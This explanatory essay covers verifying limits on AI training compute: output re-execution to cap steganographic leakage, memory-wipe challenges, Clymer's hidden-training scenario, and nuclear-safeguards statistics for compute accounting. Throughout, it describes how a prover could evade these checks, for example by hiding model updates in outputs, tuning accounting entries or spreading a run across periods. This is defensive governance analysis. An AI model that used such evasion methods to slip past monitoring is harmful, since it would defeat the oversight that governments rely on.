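Fifteen days would not be much of an obstacle to a government. Rinberg and colleagues give an example in which stealing a model takes over 200 days, which sounds much safer because the example involves far less text.

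The check is more useful against pods trying to train together. An 11 GB training update would take about a day to leave a pod through a 1 Mb/s connection. If the pod instead had to hide the update in its output, writing 40,000 tokens per second with only 0.085 hidden bits in each, sending it would take about 300 days.

Reproducing an answer exactly would reduce its hidden bits per token to zero. Cankaya argues that this is the only way to close the leak, since statistical checks can limit it but not eliminate it. But the verifier would still be checking a sample of answers. If 0.1% of answers were pure hidden data, the leak would average 0.017 bits per token across all answers, and the verifier would need thousands of checks to be likely to find one of them. Much smaller leaks would also remain. For example, Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a prover with 200,000 chips could send about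 1 kilobit a day by faking hardware failures at a normal rate.

The facility that repeats the computation needs access to the model, which may be the hardest condition for a prover to accept. The ICML proposal offers three ways to protect the model. The prover can repeat the computation inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, the verifier can repeat it inside an enclosure that the prover controls, or the prover can supply a zero-knowledge proof.

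### Filling the memory

A prover that can't send a hidden model out may keep it in the building. To rule this out, a verifier can have the prover fill the memory with random-looking data, then ask for the contents of randomly chosen positions. If the prover answers every question correctly and on time, it must have stored nearly all the data, which leaves almost no room for anything else.

The verifier can calculate the number of questions with the formula for the number of segments to re-run, replacing the share of false segments with the hidden model's share of the memory. A pod of 128 H100s has 10,240 GB of memory on its chips. A hidden model of 3 GB would take up 0.03% of that memory, so the verifier would need about 10,200 questions for a 95% chance of detecting the model.

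The deadline prevents the prover from recalculating missing data once the verifier asks for it. samdorey's *Memory Wipes* explains how the engineering firm Amodo Design chose the numbers for its experiments. The prover generates the data from a seed, and each piece depends on earlier pieces through a chain of hashes. The verifier allows 1 millisecond for an answer. The test processor can calculate about 40,900 hashes in that time, so the verifier asks only for pieces that would take at least 65,536 hashes to recalculate.

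A prover could also try to fetch the answer from another machine. According to Cankaya's overview, reading a server's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, and fetching data from a neighbouring server takes 1 to 2 microseconds. A 1-millisecond deadline is hundreds of times too long to tell these apart, so the verifier would have to wipe all the connected machines together or disconnect them from each other. Cankaya knows of no demonstrated method that could distinguish one server's memory from another's over a network.

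Similar questions can be put to a chip while it does other work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes storing a block of data in a GPU's fast memory and asking for a hash of it at random times. If the prover has moved the block elsewhere, the answer takes longer because the block has to return over a slower connection. A prompt answer shows that particular data, such as an approved model, is in the memory, but it rules out other data only if the checked data fills the memory.

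### How long a wipe takes

Amodo Design first ran the whole procedure on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. The procedure erased over 1,900 of the 2,000 megabytes of working memory, and all of an attached drive. The engineers then measured how fast a server with NVIDIA H200 chips could calculate the hashes, and used the results to estimate how long the procedure would take on one tray of NVIDIA's larger GB200 system. Their corrected estimate is 43 minutes for everything except the disks. The original calculation left out part of the security requirement.

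Disks take much longer. The test drive was advertised at 4,000 megabytes per second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 gigabytes and took an hour and 35 minutes to fill 1 terabyte. At that rate, the 15 terabytes in a GB200 tray would take about 24 hours. Writing to several disks at once might help, as would keeping the disks outside the machines that need wiping.

The chips can't do any other work during a wipe, so the cost depends on how often the verifier requires one:

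| Time between wipes | Capacity lost without disks | Capacity lost with disks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 3% | 100% |
| 1 week | 0.4% | 14% |
| 30 days | 0.1% | 3% |

These figures exclude the time needed to ask the questions and reload the approved models. If trays are wiped one at a time while the others keep running, the prover could move data between trays, so the verifier may have to stop a whole cluster.

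The wipe will also miss some memory, because the machine needs a minimal operating system to perform the wipe. samdorey expects this to be less than 1 GB, which is too little for a large model but might be enough for a small one. The network switches also have memory, and Amodo Design has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

A more complete method may appear in *Computational accounting*, a paper that Cankaya's 2026 overview lists as "to be published soon". According to the overview, the method fills all of a machine's memory and caches with data from the verifier, who then requests the data at random positions over the network.

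### Would any of this slow training down?

Clymer's developer from *Ruling chips out by limiting their connections* updates its model on a hidden 5% of its chips and uses the other 95% to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. Any one of three measures would probably stop it, but only if the measure met a strict target. The table compares Clymer's targets with the closest results so far:

| Measure | Clymer's target | Closest result so far |
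|---|---|---|
| Accounting for declared inference | More than 95% of computation or memory | Clymer knew of no prototype |
| Wiping memory | Every few minutes | About 43 minutes for one wipe, without disks |
| Checking outputs | Less than 0.01% unexplained | Less than 0.5% unexplained, for one model |

The 95% target follows from the assumption about secret data centres. If the developer already hides 5% of its chips, hiding another 5% of the work on its declared chips doesn't add much. Reaching the target would require compute accounting for inference, in units of either computation or memory, and the developer could again exaggerate how much its requests needed. Baker and colleagues warn that a prover could even design a model whose answers are easy to predict without running it.

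Clymer aims to slow training down, which is different from enforcing a fixed limit. At 40% utilisation, 5% of the example fleet could supply 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in a quarter, well below the limit of 10^26. In a fleet of a million chips, 5% would be enough to exceed the limit.

Frequent wipes would stop the developer from loading new versions of its model onto the declared chips. A 3 GB model takes about 8 hours to load at 100 kilobytes per second. With daily wipes, the developer could still use it for the other 16 hours, but a wipe every few minutes would erase it long before it finished loading. A model would have to be no larger than about 5 MB to load within a minute, and Clymer knows of nobody who has split a 100 GB model into 20,000 pieces of that size without making it much worse. Wipes this frequent are still far from feasible, because a single wipe currently takes more than ten times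 as long as the interval between them would be.

The target for outputs is to let only 0.01% of the model's attempts get past the verifier's checks to the secret data centres. Clymer estimates that existing checks would let through about 1%, which might be enough if the developer sent only the best. In one study, results began to suffer when the model learned from only one attempt in 16. At 0.01%, the developer could train on only one in 10,000. Reproducing outputs exactly is probably the most promising way to reach this target.

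Clymer guesses that developers would need at least a year to find ways around these measures, unless AI systems were speeding up the research. All three measures restrict communication, and future training may not need as much communication as today's. Governments could use the year to develop stronger safeguards, but they couldn't count on the measures to work for longer.

One reader objected that checking outputs seems to require developers to share their model weights with an adversary. Clymer agreed that this was "a big downside" and pointed to research on splitting a model into a small private part and a larger part that is useless without it. Another reader suggested checking that an approved model's weights fill so much of each chip's memory that there is no room for training. Clymer considered this valid, but had focused on methods that require no trust in the existing hardware.

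## Deciding whether the unexplained remainder is small enough

Even with all these methods, an honest prover would still have some chip-hours that it couldn't explain, because a few log entries would be missing and some jobs would have run more slowly than the verifier assumed. The remainder is also an estimate. Suppose the verifier puts it at 25% of the example fleet's capacity but could easily be wrong by 10 percentage points. The forbidden run needs 32%, so the verifier can't tell from this figure whether there was room for it. The verifier needs a rule, agreed in advance, for when a remainder should raise an alarm.

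Harack and colleagues note that no agreement in history has been perfectly verifiable, and they treat the level of certainty as a political choice. They imagine a flawless system that covers 80% of a prover's chips, and ask how much the other 20% should worry the verifier. That depends partly on the size of the fleet. At 40% utilisation, 20% of the example fleet couldn't complete the forbidden run in a quarter, but 20% of a million-chip fleet could complete six such runs.

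### Material unaccounted for

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has the same problem at plants that handle plutonium as a liquid or powder. At the end of each period, inspectors compare the amount that should be there with the amount they can measure:

material unaccounted for = (stock at the start + material received − material sent out) − stock at the end

If a plant starts the year with 400 kg of nuclear material, receives 7,500 kg and sends out 7,480 kg, it should have 420 kg left. If inspectors find 405 kg, then 15 kg is unaccounted for. According to the IAEA's glossary of safeguards terms, this difference should be zero for items that inspectors can count, such as fuel assemblies, but not for bulk material, because every measurement has some error. Computing is more like bulk material, even though the chips that do it can be counted.

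To interpret a shortfall, inspectors need its standard error (σ), the typical size of the difference that measurement errors alone would cause. A 15 kg shortfall is unremarkable if σ is 20 kg but alarming if σ is 3 kg.

They also need to know how much missing material matters and how soon they must detect the loss. The IAEA's "significant quantity" is roughly the amount that might be enough to make a bomb, which for plutonium is 8 kg. The timeliness goal is one month for separated plutonium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel and one year for low-enriched uranium. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, traces these goals to provisional guidelines that the agency's advisers proposed in 1977. Cochran thinks that 8 kg is about eight times too high and that one month is too long, since the IAEA estimates that a state could turn plutonium compounds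 into weapon parts in one to three weeks.

A compute limit of 10^26 FLOP is a kind of significant quantity. The timeliness goal would have to be stricter than for plutonium, because a finished model needs no conversion before someone can use or copy it. To stop a run, a verifier has to detect it before the run ends. The whole example fleet could finish the forbidden run in 29 days, and a third of the fleet could finish it just as the quarterly account closed.

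### A small error on a large flow

Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to reprocess 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, which contain about 7.5 tonnes of plutonium. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, describes a calculation that Marvin Miller of MIT made in 1990. The expected measurement error at such plants was 1%, or about 75 kg a year at Rokkasho. That is already more than nine significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95% chance of detecting a loss, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the loss would have to be much larger:

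smallest detectable loss = 3.29 × relative error × throughput = 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 kg ≈ 246 kg

This is more than 30 significant quantities. The IAEA once used this formula to set its practical targets but had dropped it by 1991. Lyman suspects dropping it helped hide how poorly the accounting performed. The IAEA's glossary still gives an expected error of 1% for plutonium reprocessing.

Better instruments only partly solve the problem. *Volume Measurement System for Plutonium Nitrate Solution and its Uncertainty* (Hosoma, 2010) reports on a system that measured the volume of plutonium solution in a tank over 15 years. Its random error was under 0.15%, and its systematic error, which stays the same from one measurement to the next, was under 0.1%. If Rokkasho measured everything with a systematic error of 0.1% and no other errors, the smallest detectable loss would still be about 25 kg,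 or three significant quantities.

### The same test for compute

The factor of 3.29 comes from the normal distribution, the bell-shaped curve that many measurement errors follow. An honest prover's result exceeds its average by more than 1.645σ only 5% of the time, so the verifier sets the alarm there:

alarm level = average honest remainder + 1.645σ

To trigger the alarm 95% of the time, a violation has to raise the average remainder by another 1.645σ beyond that level, which makes 3.29σ in total. The verifier can turn this around. If it knows how large a run it must detect, it can work out how much error it can afford:

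| Chips in the fleet | Share of a quarter's capacity needed for 10^26 FLOP | Largest acceptable σ, as a share of capacity | Equivalent error in an assumed MFU of 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 32% | 9.8% | 3.9 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 0.98% | 0.39 points |
| 10,000,000 | 0.32% | 0.098% | 0.04 points |

The last column assumes that the whole fleet does declared training. For 100,000 chips, the verifier has to know the model FLOP utilisation (MFU) to within about four points, which seems achievable for ordinary training on familiar hardware. For a million chips, the margin is only four-tenths of a point. Baker and colleagues mention that the speed of Meta's Llama 3 training varied by 1–2% with the time of day because of temperature. An uncorrected error of that size would use up the entire margin for a million chips.

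Current estimates of utilisation are much less precise than this. Utilisation of 40% and of 50% are both plausible for a training run, and power readings could miss hidden work equal to 34% of capacity even after the verifier re-runs the declared job (see *Estimating how much computing the chips did*). The published measurements come from single chips, small groups of chips or simulations, so the error for a whole fleet is still a guess.

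The table also makes detection look easier than it is, because it assumes that a cheat's forbidden run would add to the remainder honest provers leave. Suppose honest provers usually leave 10% of their capacity unexplained. A cheat with more complete records could use that 10% for the forbidden run and would need only another 22%. To detect this just as reliably in the example fleet, the verifier would need a σ of no more than 6.7%.

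The connection limits that Scher and Thiergart propose would reduce the error without better estimates of utilisation. If the verifier could rule out 90% of a million-chip fleet because those chips were either switched off or subject to the limits, a 10% error on the remaining tenth would be 1% of total capacity. But the verifier would depend heavily on the limits, since a flaw in them could put hundreds of thousands of chips back into the remainder at once.

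The verifier also needs to know σ, or at least how often an honest fleet would exceed the alarm level. Kimpson and colleagues set the threshold for their data-centre power detector so that 1% of simulated recordings without a large training run exceeded it. At a real site, the verifier would need recordings known to contain no training, or artificial ones based on the recordings it was testing. Someone would therefore have to monitor the fleet closely for a while before the verifier could rely on the statistical test.

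### How many false alarms to accept

With a false-alarm rate of 5% per quarter, an honest prover would set off an alarm about once every five years. That may be tolerable between two governments, but false alarms increase with the number of provers. Suppose 50 companies each file four accounts a year, and one of the 200 accounts hides a forbidden run. The verifier can expect about ten false alarms and probably one real one, so about ten out of eleven alarms would concern honest companies.

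The IAEA's glossary gives 1% as a typical false-alarm rate. At that rate, the 50 companies would produce about two false alarms a year. To keep a 95% chance of detection, the verifier would have to reduce σ from 9.8% to 8.1% of the example fleet's capacity.

Lyman argues instead for accepting more false alarms about plutonium. People accepted more false alarms at airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because missing one attacker could do so much harm, and Lyman thinks the same reasoning applies here. It could also apply to compute if the forbidden model would be dangerous enough, but only if investigating an alarm is cheap and doesn't amount to an accusation.

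### Errors that do not average out

A large fleet might seem to make precise accounting easier, since errors on individual chips should cancel out. This works only for errors that are independent of each other. If N chips each have a random error r and they all share a bias b, the error of their average is:

σ = √(r² ÷ N + b²)

Suppose the estimate for each of the 100,000 chips has a random error of 20%, and all the estimates share a bias of 5%. In the fleet total, the random error shrinks to about 0.06%, but the total error is still about 5% because measuring more chips does not reduce the bias.

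An error in the assumed MFU is this kind of bias, because the verifier applies the same assumption to every similar job. In a fleet ten times as large, the same error can hide ten times as much compute.

Nuclear inspectors estimate bias by measuring standards, which are samples of known value. A verifier could similarly run known jobs on randomly selected chips in the prover's fleet. This would reveal a faulty meter or an understated peak rate. It wouldn't reveal a more efficient training method that the prover uses only for its own work, and a cheating prover would want to keep such a method secret. Baker and colleagues hope that a new method would change the pattern of power use, so that comparing patterns could expose it.

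Sometimes the only solution is to measure in a different way. At a plutonium fuel plant in Tokai, Japan, powder stuck to the equipment inside sealed gloveboxes, and by 1994 about 69 kg of plutonium was unaccounted for. The plant measured the powder through the glovebox walls with an instrument whose uncertainty was about 15%, partly because of bias. Even if all 69 kg was in the gloveboxes, the uncertainty was more than 10 kg, so the IAEA couldn't rule out that a significant quantity had gone elsewhere. According to Lyman, the agency wanted the operator to cut the gloveboxes open and analyse the powder directly.

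### Small diversions over many periods

A prover can also spread the forbidden run over several accounting periods. CNIC points out in *Japan's Separated Plutonium Inventory (as at 2004)* that the amount of plutonium unaccounted for may be below a significant quantity every year and still add up to more than that over several years. Inspectors therefore add up the differences from successive periods and look for trends. An honest plant should have apparent gains in some years and apparent losses in others. If there is a loss every year, either the measurements are biased or someone is taking material.

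*Balancing a fleet's capacity against its declared use* explains why the verifier should carry the remainder forward. Measurement error makes this less effective than it sounds. Suppose σ is 9.8% of the example fleet's capacity each quarter, and the prover uses 8% of capacity in each of four quarters. The verifier allows a 5% chance of a false alarm over the whole period:

| Timing of the run and type of test | Chance of detection |
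|---|---|
| Whole run in one quarter, tested that quarter | 95% |
| Run spread over four quarters, each tested separately | 28% |
| Run spread over four quarters, running total tested at the end, with independent errors | 50% |
| Run spread over four quarters, running total tested at the end, with the same error every quarter | 21% |

The running total helps because independent errors partly cancel, while the hidden hours keep adding up. A constant bias also adds up. To detect the slow run 95% of the time, the verifier would need a quarterly σ of 4.9% if the errors are independent, but 2.4% if the same error recurs.

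More frequent accounts help against a prover who tries to exceed the limit quickly. Miller calculated that weekly inventories could detect the sudden loss of 8 kg from a large plutonium plant. But each inventory takes about a week, and the plant can't run during it, so weekly inventories would leave no time for production. Software could produce weekly compute accounts much more easily, as long as the evidence also arrived weekly.

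A prover may also try to make the remainder look normal. The IAEA's glossary uses the term "MUF tuners" for entries, such as waste and corrections, that an operator can adjust to bring the material unaccounted for (MUF) to a convenient figure. In a compute account, a prover could adjust the entries for broken chips, idle time and work repeated after crashes in the same way. A remainder that stays close to its average while these entries keep growing deserves a closer look.

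The glossary also distinguishes hiding a loss in measurement error from hiding it by falsifying records. The balance test is for the first method. It doesn't detect an invented job that fills the gap exactly, so the verifier also re-runs random samples (see *Checking that declared workloads really ran*).

### Combining several kinds of evidence

If a cheat has to defeat two independent methods, its chances multiply. Harack and colleagues give an example in which a prover has a 20% chance of evading one method and a 5% chance of evading another:

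chance of evading both = 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.01

Two methods that each miss cheating fairly often would together detect it 99% of the time, but only if both cover the same hiding place. A power meter on declared chips, for example, does not help find a hidden building.

The two methods may also fail for the same reason. Suppose both rely on the same camera system to rule out tampering, and the prover has a 4% chance of defeating the cameras and so evading both methods. If the overall chances of evading each method are still 20% and 5%, the chance of evading both is about 4.2%, roughly four times the 1% obtained by multiplying the two. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification, ranging from security features in chips to national intelligence, as "largely independent". Staff interviews and chip security probably do fail for different reasons, but this is less likely for a power sensor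 and a network tap in the same building, guarded by the same people.

False alarms can have common causes too. In Kimpson's test, the detector examined short windows of electrical current and raised an alarm when it flagged at least three of five consecutive windows. It wrongly flagged about 0.1% of idle windows. If these mistakes were independent, about one in 100 million groups of five would contain three or more. Yet the detector raised a false alarm within 8.8 hours, which suggests that the mistakes came in clusters.

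Such detectors would produce thousands of false alarms across a fleet. But a large run needs thousands of chips, so the verifier could ignore isolated alarms and respond only when many chips raise them together. The detector wrongly flagged 0.6% of windows while the chip was generating answers. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce around 600 false alarms at any moment, give or take about 50 if the errors were independent, and a run on 32,000 chips would be obvious. But a software update that changed how declared jobs use power could trigger alarms across the whole fleet at once.

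Adding methods also creates more chances for a false alarm. If six independent methods each have a 5% false-alarm rate, about 26% of honest accounts will set off at least one alarm. Requiring two alarms before taking serious action reduces this to 3%, but it also misses more violations. If each method has a 50% chance of detecting a violation, at least one will detect it 98% of the time, but at least two will detect it only 89% of the time. A reasonable compromise would be to ask questions after one alarm and take stronger measures after two.

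### Deterring a prover who has to stay hidden

These standards may be higher than necessary to discourage cheating. The IAEA's objective, as Cochran quotes it, includes "deterrence of such diversion by the risk of early detection". For a prover who wants to stay in the agreement, Cankaya requires only that the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain (see *Monitoring what enters, leaves and stays in a data centre*).

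For a fleet of a million chips, a verifier whose σ is 5% of capacity has five times the σ that the standard test allows. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it would detect the forbidden run only 16% of the time. That could still deter a prover who, if caught, would lose more than about six times what it hoped to gain. If the prover attempted such a run every quarter for two years, and the errors were independent, its chance of getting caught at least once would be about 75%.

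The condition is less reassuring when the gain is very large. A government that expected a lasting military advantage from the model might accept any penalty that other countries could still impose afterwards. The verifier also can't observe how likely the prover thinks it is to be caught, and a prover that overestimates its ability to hide may cheat even when the condition is met.

Cankaya identifies another weakness, which is that the prover can blame a malfunction. The condition therefore needs another term:

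chance of an alarm × chance that the alarm leads to a penalty × cost of the penalty > expected gain

If only half of the alarms for real violations led to a penalty, the penalty in the million-chip example would have to be about 13 times the prover's expected gain. A violator could also claim that its alarm was false, because a published false-alarm rate of 5% means that honest provers sometimes trigger the alarm. This claim is less plausible if the alarm goes off again the next quarter, since false alarms in two successive quarters should occur by chance only once in 400 pairs, unless a lasting bias caused both.

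Cankaya expects that if every mismatch were treated as a violation, false positives would cause the agreement to collapse. Cankaya recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which faults are common, but does not say which procedure would satisfy both sides.

### Responding to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues describe a series of responses to evidence that suggests a violation but doesn't prove it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would add challenge inspections of facilities suspected of exceeding a compute threshold. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows its member states to request challenge inspections.

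| Response | What happens | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Clarification | A standing commission of experts asks the prover to explain the discrepancy | A guilty prover gains time |
| Focused investigation | The verifier checks more chips, jobs and staff at the suspect site | It costs much more than routine checks |
| Challenge inspection | Inspectors visit a suspect site at another state's request | The site may hold unrelated secrets |
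| More intrusive checks | Tests reveal more than a yes or no, and inspectors may eventually read the code | The prover may lose trade or military secrets |
| Precautionary shutdown | The prover switches off some or all of its declared chips during the investigation | Customers lose service, and hidden chips can keep running |
| Partial penalty | The other parties impose a smaller penalty, or impose the full one with some probability | The prover may be innocent |

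Focused investigations also give honest provers a reason to keep good records, because being investigated is burdensome. Partial penalties are meant for a prover who commits a series of small violations, each too ambiguous to punish in full.

A shutdown would stop any forbidden run on the declared chips, but it is expensive. At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in another calculation, switching off the example fleet costs $4.8 million a day, or about $67 million for two weeks. If the prover is innocent, it will probably want compensation and may resist the next request. The political damage from a false accusation can be far greater, and Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning.

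Large discrepancies can have innocent explanations, but a revised account can reduce a discrepancy without settling what happened. In January 2003, Japan announced that the reprocessing plant at Tokai had extracted 206 kg less plutonium than expected since 1977, enough for about 25 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Three months later, the government reduced the figure to 59 kg and blamed a computational error, according to The Japan Times' *Tokai plutonium removal figures revised* (2003). It attributed most of the difference to plutonium in liquid waste. Lyman doubts that anyone could know the revised amounts so precisely, because plutonium in waste is hard to measure.

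A real but accidental loss can also set off an alarm. At the Thorp plant in Britain, a broken pipe leaked solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The accounting staff were the first to notice something wrong, in March 2005, but the leak had started eight months earlier and took another month to confirm. In a data centre, the equivalent might be a fault that made thousands of chips repeat the same work without recording it.

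Investigations can take much longer than the violation they concern. The operator of the Tokai fuel plant refused to open its gloveboxes until a campaign group made the dispute public in 1994. It then spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, but did not bring the missing amount below 10 kg until November 1996. In two years, a prover could complete eight forbidden runs using a third of the example fleet. Harack and colleagues expect verifiers to want short delays, but provers to prefer longer ones because old records reveal less about current work.

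Baker and colleagues estimate that the cost of checks rises roughly in proportion to their speed, and they see little value in saving a few hours if diplomats then need days to decide. Setting a deadline for each response would be more useful. They also suggest that an agreement could make refusing to cooperate a violation in itself. The verifier would then have clear grounds to act against a prover who refused to open its records, even if the verifier never found out what the chips had been doing.
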